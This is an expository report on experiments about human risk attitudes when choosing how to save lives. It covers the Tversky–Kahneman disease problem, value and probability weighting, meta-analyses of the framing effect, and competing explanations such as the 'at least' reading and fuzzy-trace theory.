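# Experimental evidence on human risk attitudes in choices about saving lives

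## What does it mean to be risk averse about lives?

Risk attitudes about lives are people's preferences between saving a definite number of people and taking a chance on saving more. Health officials, rescue crews and safety regulators face such choices. Since about 1980, psychologists and economists have studied how ordinary people make them, mostly by giving people short written problems and counting how many choose each option.

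In the most famous of the problems, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine a disease outbreak expected to kill 600 people and choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Tversky and Kahneman called the illness "an unusual Asian disease", and textbooks adopted that name for the problem. This report calls it "the disease problem".

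Both programmes have the same expected number of survivors, 200. For the second, risky programme, this is one third of 600 plus two thirds of zero. The expected number is an average over many imagined repetitions. Over 300 such outbreaks, the risky programme would succeed about 100 times and save about 60,000 people, roughly as many as a programme that saved 200 every time. In any single outbreak, though, the risky programme saves either all 600 people or no one.

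The programme with the certain toll is the sure option, and the other is the gamble. When both have the same expected number of survivors, a person who prefers the sure option is risk averse about lives, someone indifferent between them is risk neutral, and someone who prefers the gamble is risk seeking. The expected numbers must be equal because otherwise a preference may not reflect an attitude to risk. If the gamble had only a one-in-ten chance of saving the 600, its expected number of survivors would be 60, and a person could turn it down simply because it saves fewer people on average.

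These labels apply more safely to a choice than to a person. The stricter definition that the philosopher Shang Long Yeo borrows from work on money in *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences* requires the same preference at every size of benefit, and somebody might well prefer the sure option with 600 lives at stake but the gamble with six. The labels also fit a group loosely. In the 1981 study, 72 percent of 152 students chose the sure option, while most of a second group, which read the same outcomes described as deaths, chose the gamble. In the first group, the shares choosing the sure option and the gamble add up to 100 percent, with no entry for indifference, so any risk-neutral students had to pick one or the other.

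### Putting a value on a number of lives

The usual explanation of such choices is the shape of a person's value function, which gives the value they attach to each number of lives saved. In a smaller version of the problem, three people are in danger. The sure option saves one of them, and the gamble has a one-in-three chance of saving all three and otherwise saves nobody. Suppose that a person evaluates each option by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results, and that saving nobody has value zero. Here are three decision-makers who all give the first life saved a value of 10.

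| Value function | One saved | Two saved | Three saved | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concave (each further life adds less) | 10 | 16 | 20 | 10 | 6.7 |
| Straight (each life adds the same) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Convex (each further life adds more) | 10 | 25 | 45 | 10 | 15 |

The person with the concave function takes the sure option, because the second and third survivors add too little value to make up for the two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The person with the straight function is indifferent, and the person with the convex function gambles. With 600 people, the comparison is between v(200), the value of saving 200, and one third of v(600). For example, if value rises with the square root of the number saved, the sure option is worth about 14.1 and the gamble about 8.2.

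If every life counts the same, then saving the 600th person adds exactly as much value as saving the first, so the function should be a straight line. Yeo notes that counting lives equally implies risk neutrality when combined with expected utility theory, the standard theory on which a rational person picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value.

The case for risk neutrality is stronger for lives than for money. A person has good reason to value the second fifty dollars less than the first, because she spends the first fifty on what she needs most. But the 600th person saved gains a whole life, just as the first does. Still, the argument assumes that value adds up person by person and that averaging over chances is the right way to choose. Someone who thinks that all lives matter equally can reject either premise. He might hold that the death of an entire community is a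 further loss on top of the 600 deaths, or deny that averaging is the right way to make a choice that comes only once.

Tversky and Kahneman wanted to describe how people actually choose. Their prospect theory measures outcomes as gains or losses from a neutral reference point, and they meant it to apply to money, time and numbers of lives. They proposed that the value function is commonly S-shaped, concave for gains and convex for losses, and steeper for losses than for gains. For example, the difference between gaining $10 and gaining $20 feels larger than the difference between gaining $110 and gaining $120. By the same reasoning, the first hundred people saved in the disease problem make more of an impression than the sixth hundred. People can have this impression without believing, on reflection, that the sixth hundred are worth less.

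### A second route to the same choice

People can choose the sure option for reasons other than a curved value function. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, the philosopher Lara Buchak illustrates the difference with two characters, Alice and Bob. Offered $50 or a coin flip between $0 and $100, both take the $50. Alice does so because she needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would value the second $50 as much as the first, but he cares about the gamble as a whole, and in particular how badly it can turn out.

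Buchak's formula for Bob starts with the worse outcome and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on its probability. Expected utility theory uses the probability itself as the weight. Buchak allows the weight to be any function r(p) that runs from 0 to 1 and never falls as the probability rises. If r(p) = p², a one-half chance gets a weight of one quarter, so a coin flip between $0 and $100 is worth $25 to someone who values each extra dollar equally.

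Suppose Alice and Bob both face the outbreak problem. Alice's value function for lives is the square root, and she uses ordinary probabilities. Bob counts every life equally but weights each probability by its square. For Bob, the one-in-three chance of saving 600 people gets a weight of one ninth, so it is worth as much as saving about 67 people for certain. For Alice, it is worth a third of the square root of 600, or about 8.2, which is also the value she gives to saving about 67 people for certain. They agree on any gamble that offers some chance p of saving a group and otherwise saves nobody, since both consider it as good as saving p² times the size of the group for certain. So an experimenter could collect hundreds of answers to problems like the 1981 one and still not know whether they came from Alice or Bob.

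Alice and Bob choose differently between saving 200 people for certain and a coin flip that saves either 100 or 400. Alice averages the square roots of 100 and 400 and gets 15. The square root of 200 is about 14.1, so she gambles. Bob starts with the 100 people saved either way and adds a quarter of the 300 more who might be saved. That gives 175, which is less than 200, so he takes the certain option.

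EconPort's *The Dual Theory* describes Menahem Yaari's theory as linear in payoffs and non-linear in probabilities, the reverse of expected utility. Prospect theory allows both to be non-linear. It combines a value function v with a probability weighting function w(p), which overweights low probabilities, underweights moderate and high ones, and gives certain outcomes their full weight. In the disease problem, it predicts that a person will choose to save 200 people for sure over a one-in-three chance of saving 600 if v(200) divided by v(600) is larger than w(1/3). A single choice shows only which of these two quantities is larger, not the value of either. A person could choose the sure option because a one-in-three chance feels like one in four, even with a linear value function, or because their value function is concave, even with undistorted probabilities.

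An epidemic question mentioned by Tversky and Kahneman suggests that choices about lives depend on how people weight probabilities as well as how they value the lives lost. Most respondents found a sure loss of 75 lives worse than an 80 percent chance of losing 100. Yet when both probabilities were cut to a tenth, most preferred a 10 percent chance of losing 75 lives to an 8 percent chance of losing 100. If people multiplied values by plain probabilities, the first answer would mean that losing 75 lives is more than 80 percent as bad as losing 100, and the second that it is less than 80 percent as bad. No value function fits both answers, so people must be weighting the probabilities, most likely by giving extra weight to certainty. Tversky and Kahneman give no percentages for this question, so it is hard to say how strong the pattern was.

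There is more evidence about risk aversion with money. Buchak cites a result by the economist Matthew Rabin about people who would refuse a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110 no matter how rich they were. If they refused only because each extra dollar is worth less to them than the last, they would also have to refuse a coin flip between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum at all, which hardly anyone would do.

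Inferring a value function directly from choices can give it the wrong shape. *Eliciting Public Risk Preferences in Emergency Situations*, published in *Decision Analysis*, reports experiments on fires, air crashes and accidents at sea. Respondents tended to choose the risky rescue, which under expected utility theory would imply a convex value function over lives. But their willingness to save one more person did not decline significantly as the number in danger grew, which did not fit that shape. When the experimenters asked a second set of questions and allowed for distorted probabilities, most respondents' value functions came out concave, which on its own would have made them risk averse.

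One procedure measures how a respondent values lives saved without needing to know how she weights probabilities. Suppose a coin flip decides how many people each of two programmes saves. Programme A saves 100 on heads and 50 on tails. Programme B saves only 10 on tails, and the respondent says it must save 160 on heads to be as good as A. Suppose she is then asked the same question with 160 in place of A's 100, and answers 230. Both times, the extra lives on heads made up for the same shortfall on tails at the same odds, so the weight she gives to a coin flip cancels out. Going from 100 to 160 must therefore be worth as much to her as going from 160 to 230. The second increase is larger, 70 lives rather than 60, so her value function is concave. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016), two economists' review of research on risks to many lives, describes two studies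 that used this procedure. The procedure's weakness is that each answer feeds into the next question, so an early error affects all the later answers. The alternative is to fit the value and weighting functions together to many separate choices, which runs into what Tversky and Kahneman called "serious experimental and statistical difficulties".

The importance of this difference depends partly on how one interprets the weights. In prospect theory, they describe how people depart from the standard theory. Buchak thinks that a person may rationally have them. In her theory, the risk function is neither a belief nor a desire, but a measure of how someone goes about realising his aims. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran 2026) extends her approach. If Buchak is right, a respondent who saves the 200 for certain may value all 600 people equally but refuse to risk saving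 no one for a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. His answer would then not show that he cares less about the last 400. Another possibility is that he doesn't believe the stated probability, since, as Rheinberger and Treich point out, respondents may substitute their own.

### What kind of evidence the answers are

Almost all the data are answers to questions about imaginary people, because experimenters can pay respondents according to their choices when the stakes are a few dollars but not when the stakes are deaths. Rheinberger and Treich call the studies "hypothetical by necessity". The nearest check is an experiment with money. Tversky and Kahneman first gave students a pair of hypothetical choices, in which 84 percent took a sure gain of $240 over a 25 percent chance of $1,000, and 87 percent preferred a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. They then gave the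 pair to a new group with the sums divided by 50, and let one participant in ten play for real money. This time 67 percent took the sure gain and 86 percent gambled on the loss. The pattern held with real payment, though the caution about gains looks weaker. It is unknown whether a result for sums of $5 to $20 carries over to 600 lives.

Respondents also have to act as a planner deciding for strangers, a role few of them have ever had. They usually judge one problem in isolation and are told to ignore what each option would cost society, whereas a real health official has a budget, precedents and people to answer to. Most respondents are American or European, and most problems put fewer than 1,000 lives at risk. The answers still have some value, but a percentage from one of these studies describes how people respond to a paragraph, and a small change in the paragraph may change the percentage.

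The question "Which of the two programs would you favor?" elicits a preference, and Yeo objects that a preference can differ from a moral judgment: a respondent may think one option morally required and still not want to choose it because its possible consequences make him squeamish. The two may often agree, though. In one set of problems that Rheinberger and Treich review, respondents said both which option they preferred and which was fairer, and the two answers almost always matched. Neither answer establishes what those people would do in a real outbreak if they had the power to choose, and experimenters cannot put 600 lives at stake to find out.

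## Do people gamble more when outcomes are described as deaths?

When the disease problem described outcomes as lives saved, 72 percent of students chose the sure option. Tversky and Kahneman gave another 155 students the same story but described the outcomes as deaths. Under one programme, 400 people would die. The other offered a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 people would. This time 22 percent chose the sure option and 78 percent gambled.

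Both groups faced the same outcomes, since 200 of 600 people survive if exactly 400 die. Some researchers suspect, however, that respondents read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the versions differ. Psychologists call the description in terms of lives saved the gain frame and the one in terms of deaths the loss frame. The framing effect is the difference between the frames in the share of people who choose the sure option. Here it was 50 percentage points (72% minus 22%).

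Each student saw only one frame, so no student gave two conflicting answers. If the two groups were alike, between 50 and 72 percent of the students would have taken the sure option in the gain frame and gambled in the loss frame. It would be 72 percent only if everyone who chose to save 200 people for certain would have gambled when the outcomes were described as deaths. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, counts about three-quarters of the participants as showing the effect, which is roughly the most that the data allow, but some of the 72 percent may prefer certainty however the outcomes are described.

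### Saved from what, lost from what

Prospect theory explains the switch by a change in the reference point from which people count gains and losses. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of a man at the races who has lost $140 that afternoon and is considering a $10 bet on a 15-to-1 outsider in the last race. If he counts from the money he has now, he could gain $140 or lose $10. If he counts from the money he arrived with, he could get back to zero or end the day $150 down. The second way of counting makes the bet more tempting, and people do bet on outsiders most in the last race of the day.

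The wording of the disease problem suggests a starting point for counting gains and losses. "200 people will be saved" encourages readers to start from 600 deaths and count each survivor as a gain, while "400 people will die" encourages them to start from everyone being alive and count each death as a loss. The same outcome, with 200 people alive and 400 dead, is +200 from the first starting point and −400 from the second.

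This can reverse a choice. Suppose a person values a gain of x lives at x^0.88, a common formula in work on prospect theory, values a loss of x lives at −x^0.88, and uses the stated probabilities without distorting them. The value of 600 lives is then about 278.

- In the gain frame, the sure option is worth 200^0.88, or about 106. The gamble is worth a third of 278, or about 93. She takes the sure option.
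- In the loss frame, the sure option is worth about −195, because 400^0.88 is about 195. The gamble is worth two-thirds of −278, or about −186. She gambles, because −186 is less bad.

An exponent of 0.88 bends the curve only slightly. It makes saving 600 lives worth about 2.6 times as much as saving 200, while a straight line would make it worth three times as much. In the loss frame, it makes 400 deaths about 70 percent as bad as 600, rather than two-thirds as bad. On this account, people who accept the gamble give the last 200 of the 600 deaths less weight than they should if every death counts the same.

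The extra weight that prospect theory gives to losses does not explain this result. If every loss counted double, the values in the loss frame would be −390 for the sure option and −371 for the gamble, and she would still gamble. The extra weight matters when a single gamble mixes gains with losses, as the last bet at the races does, but each frame of the disease problem contains only one or the other.

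Taken literally, the calculation implies that everyone should take the sure option in the gain frame and gamble in the loss frame, but 28 percent and 22 percent of the students, respectively, did the opposite. Kühberger points out that prospect theory has no account of error, so it can't predict how many people will do this. Researchers usually test its predictions against an even split, and a result of 72 percent differs clearly from that. If they tested against 100 percent, they would reject prospect theory just as firmly. He cites Huizenga and colleagues (2023), who wrote out four models of the framing effect and tested them against one another. A hybrid of several models best fitted most people's choices.

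### What probability weighting adds

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people's tendency to underweight moderate and high probabilities also contributes to both majorities. If a one-in-three chance is weighted as 0.30 and a two-in-three chance as 0.60, the gamble in the gain frame is worth about 84 instead of 93, compared with 106 for the sure option. In the loss frame, the gamble is worth about −167 instead of −186, compared with −195 for the sure option. Both preferences become stronger, and the one in the loss frame strengthens more.

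Probability weighting can also cancel the preference for the sure option in the gain frame. With the 0.88 exponent, the sure option wins there only if the one-in-three chance gets a weight below about 0.38. Somebody who gives it a weight of 0.40 gambles in the gain frame, and also gambles in the loss frame as long as she gives the two-in-three chance a weight below about 0.70. The theory therefore allows for a large framing effect, a small one or none, depending on weights that the experiment did not measure. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) made the theory even more flexible by allowing different weighting functions for gains and losses.

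The 1992 version of prospect theory predicts that the framing effect should be largest at moderate odds, like those of 1981, and shrink at extreme odds. People should be risk averse about likely gains and risk seeking about likely losses, as before, but the reverse when the probabilities are low, because they overweight small chances. Take a choice between saving six of the 600 people for certain and a 1 percent chance of saving everyone. In the gain frame, people should gamble if they give the 1 percent chance a weight above about 0.017, which requires only modest overweighting. In the loss frame, the choice is between 594 certain deaths and a 99 percent chance of 600 deaths, and people who slightly underweight the 99 percent should gamble there too. If the chance of saving everyone is 99 percent instead, the same reasoning implies that they should choose the sure option in both frames.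 DeKay and colleagues (2022) found this pattern, with a smaller framing effect at probabilities such as 1 and 99 percent.

### How large is the effect?

Researchers have repeated the disease problem and similar problems hundreds of times. To combine results from different designs, they usually convert each one to Cohen's d, which measures the difference between two groups relative to the typical spread within a group. A d of 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.5 medium. In Kühberger's conversion for choices between two options, a d of 0.60 corresponds to one group choosing an option 36 percent of the time and the other 64 percent.

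Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis covered more than 100 studies with about 30,000 participants, including gambling, business and health problems of many designs. A 1999 meta-analysis by Kühberger and colleagues included only problems like the disease problem. Piñon and Gambara's *A meta-analytic review of framing effect* (2005) collected 51 studies from 1997 to 2003 and calculated a separate figure for choices between sure and risky options.

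| Evidence | Effect size | Framing effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment, 1981 (307 students) | | 50 |
| Meta-analysis of 1998 | d = 0.31 | about 15 |
| Meta-analysis of 1999, disease-type problems only | | 22 |
| Meta-analysis of 2005, risky choices only | d = 0.44 | about 21 |
| Data of 1998, re-estimated in 2018 | d = 0.52 | about 25 |
| Many Labs, 2014 | d = 0.60 | about 28 |
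| 49 countries, 2022 | h = 0.61 | about 30 |

The original experiment and the 1999 meta-analysis reported percentages, and the other figures in the last column are conversions. All the later estimates are well below the 50 percentage points found in 1981.

The re-estimate needs some caution. Journals prefer significant results, so an average of published studies usually overstates an effect. Steiger and Kühberger (2018), in *Domain and probability/expected value in risky choice framing effects*, tried to correct the 1998 figure with p-curve, a method that uses only the significant results and looks at how far their p-values fall below 0.05. A large true effect produces many very small p-values. The corrected figure was higher than the original, which Kühberger takes to mean that framing research has no publication bias.

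The increase from 0.31 to 0.52 may also be due to bias in p-curve. *Conducting Meta-Analyses Based on p Values* (van Aert, Wicherts and van Assen, 2016) showed that p-curve gives inflated estimates when the true effect varies moderately or widely between studies. It varies widely in framing research, where Steiger and Kühberger's estimates for different kinds of task range from 0.16 to 0.91. The increase therefore doesn't rule out publication bias.

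The better evidence comes from projects that reported every result. In the Many Labs project, Klein and colleagues (2014) had many laboratories repeat the same set of well-known experiments, including Tversky and Kahneman's, and pooled the answers. The difference between the frames had a chi-square statistic of 516 and a d of 0.60, which together imply a little over 6,000 respondents, about 20 times as many as in 1981.

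The largest sample comes from *To save or lose?* (Im and Chen, 2022), which analysed a survey taken during the COVID-19 pandemic. In it, 102,830 people in 49 countries answered a variation of the disease problem. The framing effect appeared in every country. Its overall size was 0.612 (95 percent confidence interval 0.568 to 0.656) in Cohen's h, which measures the gap between two percentages and reads much like d. People in more collectivist societies chose the sure option less often in both frames, and the framing effect was somewhat smaller among them.

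### A reversal or a shift?

The term "framing effect" refers to two different findings. In a full reversal, most people take the sure option in the gain frame and most gamble in the loss frame, as the students did in 1981. In a shift, more people gamble in the loss frame than in the gain frame, but the majority may choose the same option in both.

Kühberger uses a hypothetical experiment with 30 people in each frame to show that framing can affect choices even when most people gamble in both frames. Ten people choose the sure option in the gain frame, and three choose it in the loss frame. The difference is statistically significant and in the direction prospect theory predicts. But two-thirds of the people in the gain frame gamble, while prospect theory predicts that most people there will be risk averse.

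The shift toward gambling when outcomes are described as deaths replicates reliably. In *Dissecting the risky-choice framing effect* (2008), Peters and Levin call it one of the most solid findings in research on decisions, but they note that later studies did not always reproduce the reversal, in which most people choose the sure option under one description and the gamble under the other. The results from 49 countries also concern the shift. A 30-point gap between the two descriptions might mean that the sure option drew 65 percent under one and 35 percent under the other, which is a reversal, or 85 and 55 percent, which is not.

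The reversal persists when averaged over many studies, but it is modest. In the 1999 meta-analysis, 63 percent of respondents took the sure option in the gain frame and 41 percent took it in the loss frame, so 59 percent gambled when outcomes were described as deaths. By the same reasoning as for the 1981 students, as few as 22 percent of people may choose differently depending on the frame.

If people gamble more when outcomes are described as deaths, this is enough to show that wording influences choices about lives. To show that people are typically risk seeking about deaths, a majority must choose the gamble under that description, and that majority is often slim.

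### What makes the effect larger or smaller

The original problem has 600 people at risk, and most later studies kept that number. X. T. Wang reported in the 1990s that the framing effect disappeared when only 6 or 60 people were in danger, because most respondents then gambled in both frames. He suggested that people think of a small group as a family, whose members should live or die together.

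DeKay and colleagues tested group size within a much larger design. They generated many small experiments by randomly varying features of the problem: the number of lives (60, 300, 1,200 or 6,000 instead of 600), the probabilities (13 values), what was at stake (money, animals or crops instead of people), whether the options had equal expected values, and the page layout. According to Kühberger, the framing effect persisted across almost all of these variations and averaged about 26 points. This is hard to reconcile with Wang's result for 60 people, though DeKay and colleagues did not test groups as small as six.

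An experiment in Bremen supports one part of Wang's finding. Diederich, Wyszynski and Ritov (2018, *Moderators of framing effects in variations of the Asian Disease problem*) had 55 students make 480 choices each. Either about 20 to 80 people were at risk or a hundred times as many, and the chance of surviving or dying was 30, 40, 60 or 70 percent. The students saw the odds as pie charts, had one or three seconds to answer, and learned the outcome of each choice. Wyszynski and Diederich (2022, *Individual differences moderate effects in an Unusual Disease paradigm*) reanalysed the 16,432 choices of the 43 students who had passed attention checks. These students gambled in about 60 percent of trials in the loss frame and 40 percent in the gain frame. They also gambled somewhat more often when fewer people were at risk.

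The odds affected the students' choices far more than the wording did. Across both frames, they gambled in roughly three-quarters of the trials when the stated probability was above one half, and in roughly a quarter when it was below. Even if they had gambled in every loss-frame trial with the higher probabilities, they must also have gambled in at least about half of the gain-frame trials. Prospect theory predicts that people will tend to avoid the gamble in the gain frame at these odds, because underweighting a 60 or 70 percent chance of saving everyone should make it less attractive.

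These students' task differed somewhat from the disease problem, though. Someone who makes 480 quick choices and sees the result each time has good reason to think about averages, and may treat the choices as a game.

Wyszynski and Diederich found no overall difference in gambling between time limits of one second and three seconds, although several psychologists had expected people to rely more on the wording when hurried. Three seconds is still a hurry, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of real deliberation. Asking people to think harder has had clearer effects. *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* (2018) describes a study by Takemura in which the framing effect disappeared when respondents had to write down a justification for their choice. In another study, on medical decisions, listing the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment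 reduced the effect.

Peters and Levin tested whether the wording matters less to people who are good with numbers, who might notice that 400 deaths out of 600 means 200 survivors. In their study, 108 students in Iowa rated their preference from 1 (strongly for the sure option) to 7 (strongly for the gamble), then took an 11-question numeracy test. In a version of the disease problem set in Sweden, students who got at most nine questions right gave an average rating of 3.00 when outcomes were described as lives saved and 4.65 when they were described as deaths. Students who got 10 or 11 right averaged 3.63 and 4.28, a difference that was not statistically significant.

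The evidence that numeracy protects against framing is weaker than those averages suggest. Over all five of Peters and Levin's problems, numeracy did not significantly change the framing effect. When they dropped the two problems in which the frame had made no difference, the result was only marginal (p = 0.07). The more and less numerate did seem to reach their choices differently. The choices of the more numerate followed almost entirely from how attractive they had rated each option separately, while the frame had a large influence on the less numerate beyond those ratings.

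*Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* reports two experiments, with 190 students and 316 online workers, that used a problem about a $600 investment that had gone bad. Scores for reflectiveness, open-mindedness, enjoyment of thinking and confidence with numbers did not predict who would choose in line with the frame. Participants did so more often when the frame described money kept than when it described money lost, which suggests that many of them preferred the certain option in either case.

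The framing effect also depends on details of the questionnaire. Most studies list the sure option first, and people are somewhat more likely to pick the first option, which would exaggerate risk aversion in the gain frame and hide some of the gambling in the loss frame. In at least one experiment, however, more people gambled in the loss frame when the gamble came second. The effect also tends to be smaller when the same person answers both versions, probably because some people notice that the two are alike. In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, DeKay and Dou attribute part of the effect to options that mention only the survivors in one frame and only the dead in the other.

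The frame does not seem to affect choices about lives more strongly than other choices. Peters and Levin gave the same students a version about a bad stock investment, and the averages were 2.96 in the gain frame and 4.18 in the loss frame. That gap of 1.22 points is about the same as the 1.13 points for the Swedish disease. The two problems in which the frame made no significant difference were about crops in a drought and the loss of medical benefits, but the subject matter may have had nothing to do with it. In both, the gamble had a higher expected value than the sure option, and respondents leaned towards it in either frame. People may notice that an option is clearly better on average however the problem is worded, and the wording may matter most when neither option is better on average.

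## Do the two descriptions offer the same options?

The framing effect is a puzzle only if "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" describe the same programme. Arithmetically they do, but the first sentence doesn't mention the other 400 people, and the second doesn't mention the other 200. In ordinary speech, a bare number can mean "at least" that number. Someone who tells a friend that she has $20 for the taxi has not lied if she has $25. Similarly, a reader of the disease problem might take the first description to mean that the programme will save at least 200 people.

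The gamble's description is less ambiguous than the sure option's because it covers all 600 people in both outcomes and its probabilities add up to one.

The "at least" reading could produce the framing effect without a curved value function or distorted probabilities. A risk-neutral reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean anywhere from 200 to 600 survivors and expect the middle of that range, 400. The gamble saves 200 on average, so she would choose the sure option. If she reads "400 people will die" as anywhere from 400 to 600 deaths, she expects 500 deaths and 100 survivors, so she would gamble. Her choice reverses even though she picks the option she expects to save more people both times.

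### What readers take the number to mean

*Communicating numeric quantities in context* (Mandel, 2015) describes an experiment, published in 2014, in which respondents chose between two plans for 600 people in a war-torn region. The wording was close to that of the disease problem. When respondents then reported what they had taken the number in the sure option to mean, 64 percent said "at least", 30 percent said "exactly" and 6 percent said "at most".

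The framing effect appeared only among people who read the number as "at least" that many. People who read it as exact showed no effect, and the few who read it as "at most" showed the opposite pattern. Mandel found that 76 percent of people chose the better option, given how they read both options.

These results are less decisive than they look, because respondents said how they had read the numbers only after they had chosen. Someone who took the sure option in the gain frame could justify it by saying that "200" meant "at least 200", and someone who gambled in the loss frame could say that "400" meant "at least 400". If people picked the reading that suited their choice, the "at least" group would show a framing effect and the "at most" group a reversed one, which is what Mandel found.

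Jou and colleagues (1996) used a version of the story that avoids this problem, in which respondents learned that the programme would save 200 people because there would be only 200 doses of vaccine. When Mandel tested this wording, 71 percent of respondents took "200 saved" to mean at most 200, and 64 percent took "400 will die" to mean at least 400. These readings are consistent, because at least 400 people die if the programme saves at most 200. Jou and colleagues found no framing effect with the vaccine story.

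### Adding the word "exactly"

If the "at least" reading causes the framing effect, the wording "exactly 200 people will be saved" should remove it. In another of Mandel's 2014 experiments, 58 percent took the sure option in the gain frame and 26 percent in the loss frame with the usual wording. With "exactly", 59 and 43 percent did, so the framing effect halved from 32 points to 16.

Each of those groups had only about 38 people, so the 95 percent confidence interval around the 16-point effect runs from roughly −6 to 38. That range includes both zero and effects larger than the 32 points that the usual wording produced. Simmons and Nelson (2013) pointed out in *Exactly*, a post on their blog Data Colada, that the drop from 32 to 16 points was also not statistically significant (p = 0.293).

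Simmons and Nelson repeated the experiment with about 98 people per group and found a strong framing effect even with "exactly" (p < 0.001). Mandel's result also failed to replicate on the measure he had emphasized more, a scale of how strongly people preferred one option. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had been running the problem in his classes every year with "exactly" in the text. Over two years, 63 percent of his students chose the sure option when it was described as saving 200 people, and 25 percent chose it when it was described as letting 400 die. This 38-point gap, among 250 students, is larger than most estimates for the usual wording.

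Mandel welcomed the replication and published a reply on his website. Five years later he co-authored *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making*. In its investment problem, the sure option was described either as keeping "exactly one-third ($200)" of $600 or as losing "exactly two-thirds ($400)" of it. Among students, 75 percent took the sure option in the gain frame and 51 percent in the loss frame. Among online workers, 65 percent and 48 percent did. The pooled effect was d = 0.42, compared with 0.57 in 80 earlier studies of problems like the disease problem.

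Of the 76 people who had read "exactly" in 2014, 58 percent chose as the frame would predict, as did 62 and 58 percent in the two newer experiments. The same paper concludes that framing has a small effect that may or may not reach significance, depending on sample size. So the "at least" reading may explain part of the effect, but it can't explain all of it.

### Naming the survivors and the dead

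"Exactly 200 people will be saved" still mentions only the survivors. In 2001 the political scientist James Druckman gave one group a sure option under which 200 people would be saved and 400 would die. In that group 43 percent chose the sure option, compared with 68.1 percent of those who read only about survivors and 22.8 percent of those who read only about deaths.

The 43 percent is close to the midpoint of the other two figures, about 45. Each frame seems to move people away from what they would choose if they saw the whole outcome, by 25 points in one direction and 20 in the other. Without a group that sees the whole outcome, an experimenter can't tell whether the gain frame makes people more cautious, the loss frame makes them more willing to take risks, or both.

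Kühberger regards Druckman's result as preliminary evidence that an even split is the right benchmark, but notes that its cause is unclear. Druckman's description included both words ("saved" and "die") and both numbers (200 and 400), so either the words or the numbers could have made the difference. Because the experiment used only one such description, it also could not show whether two complete descriptions, one about saving and one about dying, would lead to different choices.

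Mandel's experiment on the war-torn region included a version in which 200 people would be saved and 400 would not be saved, and another in which 400 would die and 200 would not die. Stating the second number changed how people read the first. Only 24 percent now took it to mean "at least" that many, and 59 percent took it as exact. When the sure option and the gamble were both described completely, the frame had no effect on choices. Several other small studies found the same, and psychologists came to think that complete descriptions eliminate the framing effect.

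### Some saved or none saved

Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd proposed a different explanation, fuzzy-trace theory. On their account, people store both the exact numbers and a rough meaning, or gist, and decide using the simplest gist that distinguishes the options. The simplest gist of a quantity is whether there is some of it or none.

In the gain frame, the sure option becomes "some people will be saved", and the gamble becomes "some people will be saved or no one will be saved". Only the gamble includes the possibility that no one is saved, which favours the sure option. In the loss frame, the sure option becomes "some people will die", and the gamble becomes "some people will die or no one will die". Only the gamble includes the possibility that no one dies, which makes it more attractive. The numbers 200, 400 and 600 do not affect either choice.

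Researchers can test this by deleting half of the gamble's description. If they remove the "none" part, the gain frame offers 200 people saved or a one-third chance that 600 will be saved. Prospect theory predicts the same framing effect as before, because saving nobody adds zero to the gamble's value. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts no effect, because both options now reduce to "some saved". If the researchers keep only the "none" part, the options are 200 people saved or a two-thirds chance that no one will be saved. Fuzzy-trace theory then predicts a larger effect, because only the contrast between some and none remains.

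Kühberger and Tanner ran this test in 2010 with 558 people and four scenarios, about contaminated water, genetically engineered crops, a fish disease and an endangered forest. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions*, repeated it with 1,119 people in China. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, ran a third test with 1,697 American adults, who each answered four problems about a disease, a drought, an investment and animals threatened by a wildfire. The table gives the percentage who gambled, first in the gain frame and then in the loss frame.

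| Description of the gamble | Kühberger and Tanner | Zhou and colleagues | DeKay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 30, 61 | 44, 65 | 24, 48 |
| Without the "none" part | 52, 48 | 57, 54 | 37, 30 |
| Only the "none" part | 23, 78 | 31, 76 | 11, 82 |

In all three studies, the framing effect disappeared or slightly reversed without the "none" part. It grew to between 46 and 71 points when that part appeared alone. Prospect theory, as psychologists usually apply it, does not explain the result in the second row.

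Two further experiments by Zhou and colleagues used only the water story, in which children had fallen ill. The pattern held when the probability of saving all the children was 25, 47 or 72 percent, and when the options differed in expected value. The sure option protected the health of 10 children, and the gamble protected 8, 10 or 12 on average. In the gain frame, with both parts of the gamble stated, 44 percent gambled when the average was 8 and 50 percent when it was 12. People would behave much like this if they ignored the numbers or found the averages too tedious to work out.

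The deletion experiments are weaker evidence against the "at least" reading. A reader who sees only "a one-third chance that 600 people will be saved" may think the chance is at least one third, or that some people will survive even if not all 600 do. The gamble is then as open-ended as the sure option, which loses its advantage. The "at least" reading therefore predicts the same results as fuzzy-trace theory whenever part of the gamble is missing.

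| Wording | Prospect theory | Fuzzy-trace theory | "At least" reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Effect | Effect | Effect |
| "Exactly" added | Effect | Effect | No effect |
| Gamble without the "none" part | Same effect | No effect | No effect |
| Gamble with only the "none" part | Larger effect | Larger effect | Larger effect |
| Both options complete | Unclear | No effect | No effect |

The results with "exactly" favour fuzzy-trace theory over the "at least" reading. So does 2016 work by Chick, Reyna and Corbin, who trained people to fill in the missing parts of the options and still found framing effects. Prospect theory makes no clear prediction for complete descriptions, because it does not specify whether "200 saved and 400 not saved" is a gain, a loss or both.

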